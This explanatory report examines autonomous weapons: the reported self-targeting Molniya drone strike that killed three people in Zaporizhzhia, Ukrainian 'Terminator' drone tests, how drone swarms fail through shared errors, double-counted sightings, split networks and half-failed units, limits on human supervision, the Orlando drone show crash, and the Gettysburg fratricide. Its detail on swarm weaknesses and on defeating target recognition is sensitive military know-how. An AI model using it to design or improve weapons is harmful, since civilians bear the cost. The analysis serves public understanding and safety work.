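Pilots still choose the targets of drones with last-mile autonomy or fibre-optic cables, and Trench Art reports that last-mile autonomy has largely solved Ukraine's problem with jamming. So jamming close to the target does not by itself justify letting software choose the target. Software that selects targets is most useful where no pilot can see the target area, or where there are too few pilots for the drones.

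Nobody can recall an artillery shell either. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes an argument by supporters of military AI that a drone, unlike a shell or unguided bomb, can still assess the scene just before impact. This is an advantage if the software recognises a reason to break off. But a gunner chooses where the shell should land, and it arrives within about a minute, while a drone with no link to its operator may search for many minutes and attack something that was not there at launch.

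Designers must also decide what a supervised drone should do if it loses its link. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 30 drones, each about to make one attack. If 5% of the attacks would be wrong and supervisors would have stopped 80% of those, letting the drones continue alone results in 1.5 wrong attacks on average instead of 0.3. Aborting prevents all the wrong attacks but also gives up 28.5 correct ones. If the drones are over a trench line, a commander may well prefer to let them continue. Over a town where half of the attacks would be wrong, continuing would result in 15 wrong attacks and 15 correct ones.

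### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya descended towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing three people. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, tried to run as the Molniya approached and died after reaching hospital. The other two were Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The New York Times investigated the strike with the help of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined wreckage. According to The Insider's summary of the investigation, operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and software then selected the target in the last part of the flight. The software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks.

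Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the Ukrainian experts' reasons for believing that nobody was controlling the drone. The evidence supports some parts of their account better than others.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no control antennas, and none of a group of about six was transmitting | Nobody was steering them by radio | They could have been flying programmed routes to fixed points |
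| Molniya wreckage contained a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer used in robotics | The drones could process images on board | The computer might have served only for navigation |
| The computer's unencrypted memory held images of terrain | The drone could compare them with the ground below to stay on course | Navigation of this kind does not require software to select a target |
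| The code listed types of object to recognise and attack | The software could select targets | Whether this function was on, and what it detected during the attack |

Rzeczpospolita notes that a missing antenna would not prove that the drone chose its own target, since it could have followed a programmed route. The argument for self-targeting therefore depends mainly on the code. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. If so, there may have been a distribution shift between the simulated images used to train its recogniser and the real city.

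It is less certain that the drone that killed the three people had the same equipment as the drones reporters saw. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other Molniyas that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. The article did not show wreckage from the fatal drone. Mediafax describes a recovered autonomous Molniya with a different board, a FlyCore FC-202, so these drones may not all carry the same equipment.

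Nearly all the technical evidence comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, but according to Rzeczpospolita, she said this depended on the findings being confirmed.

Evidence from later drones may be harder to obtain. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that an intercepted AI Molniya drone had a separate circuit designed to destroy it if someone opened the top cover. The report relies on Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister.

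If the published account is right, the immediate failure was in navigation, because the drone had a destination but could not fly around the building in front of it. A recognition error, such as mistaking something on the wall for a tank, might have looked similar from the ground. Outsiders cannot rule out such an error without a record of what the software detected in the last seconds.

People chose to send the drone towards a petrol station, so neither fault explains its destination. Local services cited by Rzeczpospolita said the Russian drones' targets around Zaporizhzhia included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military objects. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and an explosion among propane tanks could have killed more people than the explosion at the wall. With a video link, an operator could have steered around the building, or seen Bubynets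 and broken off the attack, but could also have used the link to hit the tanks.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and other news reports call the drone fully autonomous, but its operators chose where to send it, which makes that label less certain. If their target was the station as a whole, the software chose only the point of impact, which is close to last-mile autonomy. If they sent the drone to find any propane tank in the area, the software selected the target. The published accounts fit the second reading better, but they also mention a specific station.

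The strike was part of a larger campaign. Ukraine has said that Russia began testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia in May. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska (2026), *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, he says that he had previously seen a camera and computer without a control antenna only on Russia's V2U drone.

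Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. This figure includes ordinary Molniyas, and nobody has published how many select their own targets.

The Russian crews could not call these drones back, but Ukrainians could still stop some of them. Police, the National Guard and interceptor crews brought down an AI Molniya over Zaporizhzhia for the first time in early July. Local people have stretched nets over hundreds of kilometres of road and put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise its intended target could hit something else nearby.

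Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, told the New York Times that the Russians were training the technology and would correct its errors. This may be difficult when a drone has no data link, because it cannot send back video of its last seconds. The Russians would have to rely on other drones, witnesses or what Ukraine publishes about the attack.

### Ukraine's self-targeting drones

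Ukraine may have used such weapons two years earlier. In June 2026 the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described a test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during a Ukrainian counterattack in 2024. According to RBC-Ukraine, they covered 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched for and attacked targets on their own. The operators had no connection to the drones and received no video.

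Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." If this is accurate, the drones would have attacked practically any person or vehicle the software could recognise. Only the choice of area and time would then have protected Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. A person can walk about 800 metres in ten minutes, far enough to enter an area that was clear at launch. RBC-Ukraine says such missions require very complex planning and carry serious risks of friendly fire and strikes on civilian objects.

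Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and found losses that Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". These losses suggest that some of the ten drones hit Russian targets. But nobody recorded the attacks, and other weapons used in a counterattack could have caused some of the damage. No published source identifies what each drone hit or explains what happened to the rest.

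Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and warns that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds to show whether an attack was lawful. Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off experiment. He makes drones and was speaking to journalists at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, so he had reason both to know about the test and to publicise it.

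Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. The ban cannot cover all software guidance, because last-mile autonomy is common in Ukrainian forces. Tom's Hardware describes it more narrowly, as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in that stage. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems battalion told journalists that a person still gives the final command to strike.

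The narrower version would allow Ukraine's latest tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that in recent months Ukraine had tested systems that select their own targets, using them against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said that no civilians had died. Depots and equipment are easier to distinguish from their surroundings than soldiers are from civilians, but people work at depots, and a drone could mistake a civilian fuel tank for a military one. Independent investigators have not checked Fedorov's statement, and most of the wreckage that could support or contradict it is in Russian-controlled territory.

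## What can fail in a swarm that cannot fail in a single weapon?

In a swarm, one drone's mistake can change what the others do, because the drones pool their information and divide the work among themselves. If ten drones search for targets separately, a mistake by one does not affect the other nine. The links that let working drones take over from a damaged one can also spread its errors. No public accident inquiry covers an armed swarm, so the evidence comes from laboratory robots, mathematical models, military exercises and a drone light show over a lake in Florida.

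### How a swarm coordinates

The simplest swarms have no leader and no map. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) describes laboratory robots that stay together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. If it loses contact with one robot, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours are connected to that robot. If the count is no higher than a threshold, usually two or three, the robot turns round, because the low count suggests that it is leaving the group.

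A robot that senses a target beacon raises its threshold to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses any connection. The robots that can sense the beacon then move differently from those that can't, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon, even though the software contains no instruction for the group to go there.

Drones with better radios can share a map instead. Each drone sends the others its position and its tracks, and merges what it receives into its own copy of the map. This carries the same risk of split and merged tracks as a network of radars, and if messages arrive late, the copies differ.

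The drones also have to decide who does what, and one method is an auction. Each drone calculates what a task would cost it, and the drone with the lowest cost takes the task. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, propose this rule for search-and-rescue drones:

cost = w × distance to the task + penalty

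Here w is the weight given to distance. The penalty is zero for a healthy drone. For a drone with a damaged motor, it is infinite if the task needs agility and moderate if the drone only has to hover and relay radio messages. If drone A is 300 metres from a task that needs agility and drone B is 500 metres away, A normally takes the task, but B takes it if A's motor is damaged.

Finally, several drones that can see the same object can vote on what it is.

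### When five votes are worth one

Suppose five drones vote on whether a vehicle is a howitzer or a tractor. Each drone is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if three, four or five drones are wrong:

P(wrong majority) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The 10 at the start is the number of ways to pick three drones out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The vote is wrong in under 1% of cases, so it removes more than 90% of the errors a single drone would make.

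If all five drones run the same recognition model and see the vehicle from the same side, a tarpaulin that makes the tractor look like a howitzer to one of them will probably do so to all of them. Their errors then coincide, and the error rate of the vote approaches 10%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes several units fail together.

Real swarms probably fall between the two extremes. The middle column of this table assumes that something about the scene causes every drone to err in 5% of cases, and that the drones' other errors are independent of one another.

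| Number of drones voting | All errors independent | About half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% | 10% |

When the drones in a swarm vote on a decision, adding drones greatly reduces mistakes if their errors are independent. If half the errors are shared, going from five drones to fifteen makes almost no difference, because the remaining errors are the ones that all the drones make.

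Shared errors also change how the harm is distributed across missions. If 30 drones each make one attack, with a 5% chance of attacking the wrong object, the average is 1.5 wrong attacks per mission whether or not the errors are shared. With independent errors, about one mission in 300 has six or more wrong attacks. With fully shared errors, 19 missions in 20 have none, and in the other one all 30 attacks go wrong. A commander who has seen only good missions may still see every attack go wrong in the next one if the drones all misidentify the same kind of object, such as a tarpaulin.

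The robots in Winfield and Nembrini's swarm were all identical, so a mistake in the software would have been present in every one. They write that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because no single robot is in charge, but that rules out only the breakdown of a lead robot. Their analysis covered faults in one robot or a few, and they left design errors to other work.

The obvious remedy is to make the voting drones differ from one another. One could look from the side and another from above, or one could carry a thermal camera and another a radar. Their models could also be trained on separate sets of images. All of this costs money, though, and much of the appeal of a swarm is that its members are cheap and interchangeable. Different viewpoints can also help less than expected if the drones share a model trained mostly on images from one of those viewpoints.

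### One sighting counted three times

Drones that exchange reports can lose their independence even if they carry different sensors. Suppose a district holds 20 tractors for every howitzer, and a recogniser labels each correctly 90% of the time. A single "howitzer" label multiplies the odds that the object is a howitzer by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds rise from 1:20 to 9:20, a probability of 31%, which should not be enough for an attack.

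Drone A sends this label to drones B and C, and each of them passes it to drone D as part of its own report of the scene. Only one camera has looked at the object, but if D treats the two messages as separate sightings, it multiplies the odds by 9 twice and arrives at a probability of 80%. If D also counts A's original message, it arrives at 97%. If D then asks an operator for approval, the screen may show several drones in agreement, which the operator would reasonably find persuasive.

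Engineers can prevent this by labelling each sighting with its camera and time, so that every drone counts it only once. This works only if the drones pass on the sightings themselves. If they send only their conclusions to save radio capacity, the receiver may not be able to tell which conclusions came from the same image.

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, warns that an error or malfunction can have a "snowball effect" on other members of a team. It argues that the dependencies between members become harder to manage as the number of people and machines grows, but it gives no measurements of how often errors spread.

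### Conflicting tasks and broken links

An auction for assigning targets works only if the drones receive one another's bids. If drones A and B both bid for a howitzer and neither receives the other's message, each registers itself as the winner. Both then attack, and the second strike may hit rescuers at the wreck. Outdated information can also make each drone record the task as the other's, so that neither does it. In a defensive swarm, that could let an incoming missile through.

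A longer break can split the group. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, each drone regularly signals that it is still working. If the signal stops, the others remove the drone from their roster and divide its search area among themselves. This is sensible when the drone has crashed, but jamming can also block the signal. If jamming split a swarm of 20 armed drones using this design into two groups of ten, each group would treat the other ten as lost and take over their targets, so the swarm might attack every target twice.

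Limits set by the commander can fail in the same way. If the swarm is allowed at most four attacks but its two groups count separately, it may make eight. An order to stop may reach only one of the groups.

Giacomossi and colleagues have a drone return to base when it loses contact with the rest of the swarm. That rule might not help in this split, because each drone is still in contact with nine neighbours. Designers of computer networks often handle a split by letting a group continue only if it has more than half of the members. A swarm of weapons could follow this majority rule, but once the enemy had shot down half the swarm, the survivors would have to give up the mission because they could not tell whether the missing drones were destroyed or only out of contact.

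### The robot that only half fails

Winfield and Nembrini found reasons to expect that a swarm would cope worse with a slightly damaged member than with a dead one. In a failure mode and effects analysis of their radio-linked swarm, they listed six faults that a robot could have, from failed motors to a complete loss of power. They then judged how each would affect five group behaviours, such as staying together and moving to the beacon.

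Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, the robot stopped moving while its radio continued to work. Its neighbours still treated it as a member of the swarm and stayed with it, so it could hold the whole group in place. When a robot failed completely, the others treated it as an obstacle and drove around it.

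These ratings came from reasoning about the design. Simulations suggested that the analysis would hold if fewer than 5% of the robots failed, which Winfield and Nembrini considered a very cautious limit. They concluded that swarms deserved their reputation for robustness, with partial failures as the main exception.

Bjerknes and Winfield later tested the exception on real robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They used ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that used infrared light to stay together and move towards a beacon. They disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, running each case ten times.

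| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a failed robot that caused no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors but working signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors but working signals | 1,279 seconds |

In the last case, the swarm reached the beacon in six of the ten runs and broke down completely in the other four. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed pair. The times varied a good deal from run to run, but the difference between the effects of dead and half-failed robots was still very large.

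Bjerknes and Winfield went on to calculate what would happen in larger swarms. This part is a model, not an experiment. Larger swarms of this kind move more slowly, with a speed that falls as the square root of the number of robots N. They are also wider, by the same square root, so they have farther to go to leave a failed robot behind. Together these effects make the time to get clear grow in proportion to N:

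time to get clear = 87.9 seconds × N

The constant is the measured 879 seconds divided by ten robots, so the formula gives 3,516 seconds, or about 59 minutes, for 40 robots. The researchers assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from a study of other robots. Each robot therefore has about an 11.5% chance of failing within the 59 minutes, and on average 4.6 of the 40 will fail. In the model, the swarm can recover if no more than a tenth of its robots fail. The chance that no more than four of the 40 fail is about one half.

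Adding robots beyond a certain number makes this swarm less reliable, because new failures occur faster than the group can recover from old ones. That number is higher if the robots run longer before failing. Raising their average running time from 8 to 24 hours increases the largest swarm with 90% reliability from about 20 robots to about 70.

The numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats every failure as the worst kind and extends a recovery limit observed with ten robots to a swarm of 100. It also describes a swarm that has to stay together to work, since the group needed at least five e-pucks to move to the beacon. A stuck robot does much less harm in a swarm where each robot can complete its task alone.

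Most attack drones would not anchor one another, because a quadcopter with a failed motor is likely to fall and drones with separate targets do not need to wait for each other. A closer equivalent is a drone whose camera has frozen while its radio still works. It stays on the swarm's roster, keeps its task and continues to vote.

In the voting example, suppose the object is a tractor, but one of the five drones always votes "howitzer" because its camera has frozen on an old image. The majority will then be wrong if at least two of the other four drones are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 5.2%, compared with 0.9% when all five drones work. If the faulty drone had crashed instead, and the swarm did not attack on a tied vote, the chance would be only 0.4%.

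### Designs that tolerate faults

A partly failed unit harms the swarm more than a dead one, so the swarm has to detect it and respond. Both of Winfield's papers compare this to an immune system, in which healthy robots would identify and isolate a faulty neighbour. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) argues for acting sooner, before gradual wear becomes a fault that hinders the swarm. This worked as well as or better than repair after a fault in almost all the cases tested. It suits robots that return for maintenance better than a loitering munition that flies once, although it could guide the munition's pre-launch checks.

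A drone with faulty software may be unable to report its own fault, so Giacomossi and colleagues propose a monitor on separate hardware in each drone. The monitor checks the motors, battery, navigation and radio, and rates propulsion, navigation and communication as normal, degraded or failed. It can override the mission software, and the drones use its ratings in their auctions.

The researchers' worked scenario starts with a motor that loses 40% of its thrust. Within 50 milliseconds of the fault, the monitor detects it, and within 100 it limits the drone's speed. The other drones receive the fault report by 200 milliseconds and have redistributed the work by 500. These times are design targets. The researchers traced the scenario on paper and calculated reliability with a mathematical model, but they have not built hardware or flown any drones.

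The reliability target is less than one uncontrolled crash per 10 million flight hours. They assume that the flight computer makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor itself fails dangerously once in 100 million hours. If C is the share of dangerous errors that the monitor catches, the design has to satisfy

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

which means that C has to exceed 99.91%. Whether a real monitor would catch that many is unknown until somebody injects faults into one and counts.

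Common-cause failure could also invalidate this calculation. For the loss of all navigation, the paper multiplies the failure rates of two independent channels, 10⁻⁴ each, to get 10⁻⁸ per hour. If 1% of the failures struck both channels at once, for instance through a shared software bug, the joint failure rate would be about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the calculated rate and ten times the target. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem between the monitor and the mission computer, which might share a power supply or a clock signal.

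The design is also for drones heavier than 10 kg, because smaller ones cannot carry the duplicate equipment. Its monitor would not detect a recogniser that misidentifies tractors as howitzers, since the motors, navigation and radio would still work. The researchers rate a failure to detect the target as minor for a rescue mission. If an armed swarm detects a target where there is none, the failure is much more serious and would need a different kind of safeguard.

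### Group behaviour that no single rule predicts

A swarm can also fail when every drone works and every message arrives. For example, 30 drones might each search their own sector, with a rule that a drone should join any two neighbours converging on a target. The rule makes sense for a target that needs several hits. But if a convincing decoy, such as an inflatable tank, attracts two drones, a third will join them, more will follow as the group grows, and soon most of the swarm will be above the decoy. An engineer who tested each drone alone would find that it followed its instructions.

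Winfield and Nembrini accept that a swarm could be difficult to control if it began to behave unexpectedly. To show that a swarm is safe, engineers have to list everything it must not do. No formal method produces that list, so Winfield and Nembrini recommend what they call extreme brainstorming. They also argue that simple robots with few rules make part of the job easier, and that swarms should in principle be no harder to check than other complex systems. That argument is more convincing for robots with three behaviours, like theirs, than for drones that each run a learned model with millions of adjustable numbers.

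*A checklist for safe robot swarms* notes that researchers have given limited attention to systematically assessing swarm safety, and proposes ten questions for designers to answer. When the swarm is armed, assessing its safety is also a legal problem. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists cooperation between weapons among the developments that make it harder for users to know where and when an attack will happen. A commander may understand the rule each drone follows and still be unable to predict which road the swarm will attack.

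### One person and a hundred robots

The person in charge of a large swarm cannot supervise each member individually. One person supervising 100 drones for an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each. If each drone requested approval for an attack once every ten minutes, a request would arrive every six seconds on average. Commanders of large swarms therefore give orders to groups and leave the details to software.

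The best measurements of this work come from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested swarms of air and ground robots at Army training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commander of one team's swarm during the programme's final field exercise. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components, and the researchers compared the estimate with an overload threshold.

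In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that the estimate crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time. Adams also said that the commander completed the missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind. IEEE Spectrum reports that controllers were overloaded 3% of the time in one particularly demanding multi-day experiment.

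This is good evidence that one trained person can direct 100 robots through a mission, but weaker evidence that the person can prevent mistakes. In an eight-hour day, 3% is about 14 minutes, and those minutes are unlikely to be spread at random. Workload tends to rise when robots break down or the situation changes quickly, which is also when a wrong attack is more likely. If requests for approval arrived every six seconds, a commander overloaded for three minutes would face 30 of them. An estimate of workload doesn't measure how many of those the commander would get right.

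A swarm with one commander can also need several other people to run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided its people into five roles. The commander set objectives and changed the plan, supported by a swarm operator and a "swarm health engineer", while a field operations officer led the staff who deployed and recovered the robots. Some of this work was needed only because the robots were prototypes with short battery life and the exercise had safety rules. But an army that expected one soldier to fill all five roles would be going beyond what this team tried.

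### The Orlando drone show

The accident with the most detailed public investigation involved unarmed drones with very little autonomy. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a light show of about 500 drones, each weighing roughly a kilogram, at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery.

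The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the sequence in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Before the show, about five drones failed to accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the start. They then rebooted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults. The remaining systems all showed green. But nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, and the systems could evidently show green without it.

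The drones rose unevenly instead of in flat layers. When they moved to form the first picture, they hit one another and began to fall. One missing file had put the whole fleet at risk, and collisions then spread the damage between drones.

The crew had also set up the show in the wrong position. The drones were meant to stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary. According to the preliminary report, the show was rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the fence too close to the audience, and the fence was set at 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. The rotation moved both the flight paths and the fence that should have contained them. A fence positioned separately, by measuring from the spectators, would not have moved.

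The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) puts the misalignment at 59 feet (18 metres) and says the pilot failed to update the geofence before take-off. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) adds that someone had entered an incorrect centre point in the software, and that the NTSB blamed poor oversight as well as the configuration errors.

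The drone that hit the boy had been in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet and hovered, then came down at up to 66 miles per hour. At that speed it would cover 138 feet in about a second and a half, so nobody could have stopped it once it was falling towards the crowd.

The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, lost control of 43 drones and let the rest continue, and those finished the show and landed safely. He told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. Stopping a swarm poses a risk that stopping a single weapon does not, because hundreds of drones may collide if they all stop or turn for home at once. A swarm therefore needs a stop command that keeps the drones apart. Giacomossi and colleagues give each drone its own altitude for the flight home for this reason.

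The accident is much better evidence about shared settings than about voting or auctions, because the drones followed scripts and made no choices. An armed swarm would also take its boundaries from a file, and a wrong centre point would move the permitted attack area for every drone. FOX 35 Orlando reports that Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, locked flight settings, larger safety zones and independent verification of the show's parameters. The pilot thought that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident.

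### Could opposing swarms escalate by themselves?

Some analysts fear that the autonomous systems of two opposing sides could react to each other so quickly that a small clash escalates before anyone can intervene. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, calls this a "flash war", after the sudden stock market collapses known as flash crashes.

A harmless example from 2011 shows the mechanism. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same textbook on flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule was reasonable alone, but every full round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, and the book's price eventually rose above $23 million.

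The same arithmetic applies to attacks as to prices. If side A's system answers each attack with an average of 0.9 attacks, and side B's with 1.3, each round multiplies the number of attacks by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. The exchange grows even though A's designers chose a restrained rule. If B's figure were 1.0, the product would be 0.9 and the exchange would die out. Neither side can calculate the product in advance, because each keeps its own rule secret. At 1.17 per round, one attack becomes about five after ten rounds and about 23 after twenty. If a round takes ten seconds, twenty rounds take a little over three minutes.

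Markets provide evidence that automated systems can interact this way. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators concluded that a large automated sale of futures contracts had set off the fall, and that high-speed trading programs then passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in 14 seconds. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

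The military evidence is much thinner. No public record shows two autonomous weapons escalating a fight against each other. The Patriot incidents of 2003 come closest in some respects. If Postol is right, two friendly radars interacted to produce a false missile track, which shows that automated military systems can affect each other in ways their designers did not intend. When a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, the pilot fired a missile at it within seconds. But one of the parties was a person, and the exchange ended there because the battery did not fire back. RAND, an American research institute, published a wargame in 2020 in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A wargame can show that experts find such escalation plausible, though its outcome depends on the scenario and the players.

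There are good objections to the comparison with markets. An order to sell takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, while a drone has to fly to its target and is destroyed in the attack. Two swarms that start 20 kilometres apart and fly towards each other at 100 km/h each take 6 minutes to meet, which gives officers some time to intervene. Ammunition also runs out, so an exchange cannot grow forever. Commanders can forbid their systems to attack outside a fixed area, and no army needs to give a patrol drone the authority to widen a war. People under fire also escalate, sometimes out of panic, which cannot make software break an order to hold fire.

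These objections are weaker for weapons that are already close together. Patrol boats from two navies, each armed with an automatic gun that returns fire, might pass within a few hundred metres of each other. A false track on one boat could start an exchange of fire that ends before either captain understands it. The amount of ammunition on two boats limits the deaths, but the governments would have to decide what to do next, each sincerely believing that the other had fired first.

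The exchange also had authority over all the trading programs and could pause them together, but opposing armed forces have no such shared authority. During a clash, neither side can switch off the other's weapons, and a side that pauses alone may lose its boats. Rivals could agree beforehand on minimum distances or a hotline, but to reduce the risk in the first few seconds, each would have to limit what its own systems may do without a person's approval.

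## How do investigators trace a failure to its causes?

An accident with an automated weapon usually has many contributing faults, and an armed force can't decide which ones to fix from a list alone. Investigators have several methods for working out how the faults combined. One accident is documented well enough to compare these methods. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The ship's captain decided to fire, so the case is evidence about human-machine teams, not about weapons that select their own targets.

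*Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against missiles and drones from Houthi rebels in Yemen. The cruiser also commanded air defence for the carrier strike group, which included the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts. Its Aegis combat system had three main sources of information about friendly aircraft. IFF equipment queried their transponders. Link 16, a military data network, carried each aircraft's reports of its own position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) pooled radar data from ships and aircraft.

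The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

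### The chain of events

The simplest method is to put the events in order. The times below are in UTC on 21 December. Most accounts date the accident to 22 December because local time was three hours ahead.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | *Gettysburg* reports that it has lost Link 16, which returns just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | Aircraft take off from *Truman* to strike Houthi positions |
| After 20:03 | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence |
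| 21:51 | The last strike jets land, while some air-defence jets and tankers stay in the air |
| 23:23 | *Gettysburg* detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The cruiser announces an engagement and fires its first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires a second missile at the other track |
| 23:25 | A military lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio calls, "Stop shooting at us" |
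| About 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still given no order to cease fire, almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement |

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) gives most of these times. Air Force Times puts the two launches about a minute later, between 23:25 and 23:26.

The two tracks were Super Hornets returning to the carrier after a refuelling mission. The first was flying at 300 knots and passing 2,000 feet, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The watch team on *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed. According to Air Force Times, the jets appeared to the team as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

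The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and rescuers recovered both. The crew of the second jet, five nautical miles behind, accelerated away. The missile passed about 100 feet from the aircraft after its motor burned out. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The timeline shows that only about a minute passed between the detection of the tracks and the first shot. It also helps investigators rule out explanations. The long Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the shooting, so it cannot by itself explain why the ship had no friendly label for the jets. A fault that came back later might explain it, and the investigators listed a separate problem with the position and identity messages.

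However, a chain of events has no natural starting point. If the chain starts at 23:23, the accident looks like one bad decision by a captain. It could also start months earlier, when the Navy cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the exercise was cut because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. Conditions that lasted for weeks, such as unreliable equipment, do not fit well into a timeline.

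### The fault tree

In a fault tree, engineers start from the accident and work backwards. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The unwanted event goes at the top, with the conditions that could produce it underneath. An AND gate means that all the conditions below it must hold, and an OR gate means that one is enough. A simplified tree for the Super Hornet looks like this:

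jet hit = captain unaware that the jet is friendly AND captain orders fire AND nobody stops the attack AND missile reaches the jet

captain unaware = IFF fails AND Link 16 fails AND CEC fails AND no operator's warning gets through

IFF fails = aircraft does not answer OR ship's equipment fails OR ship's software does not display the answer

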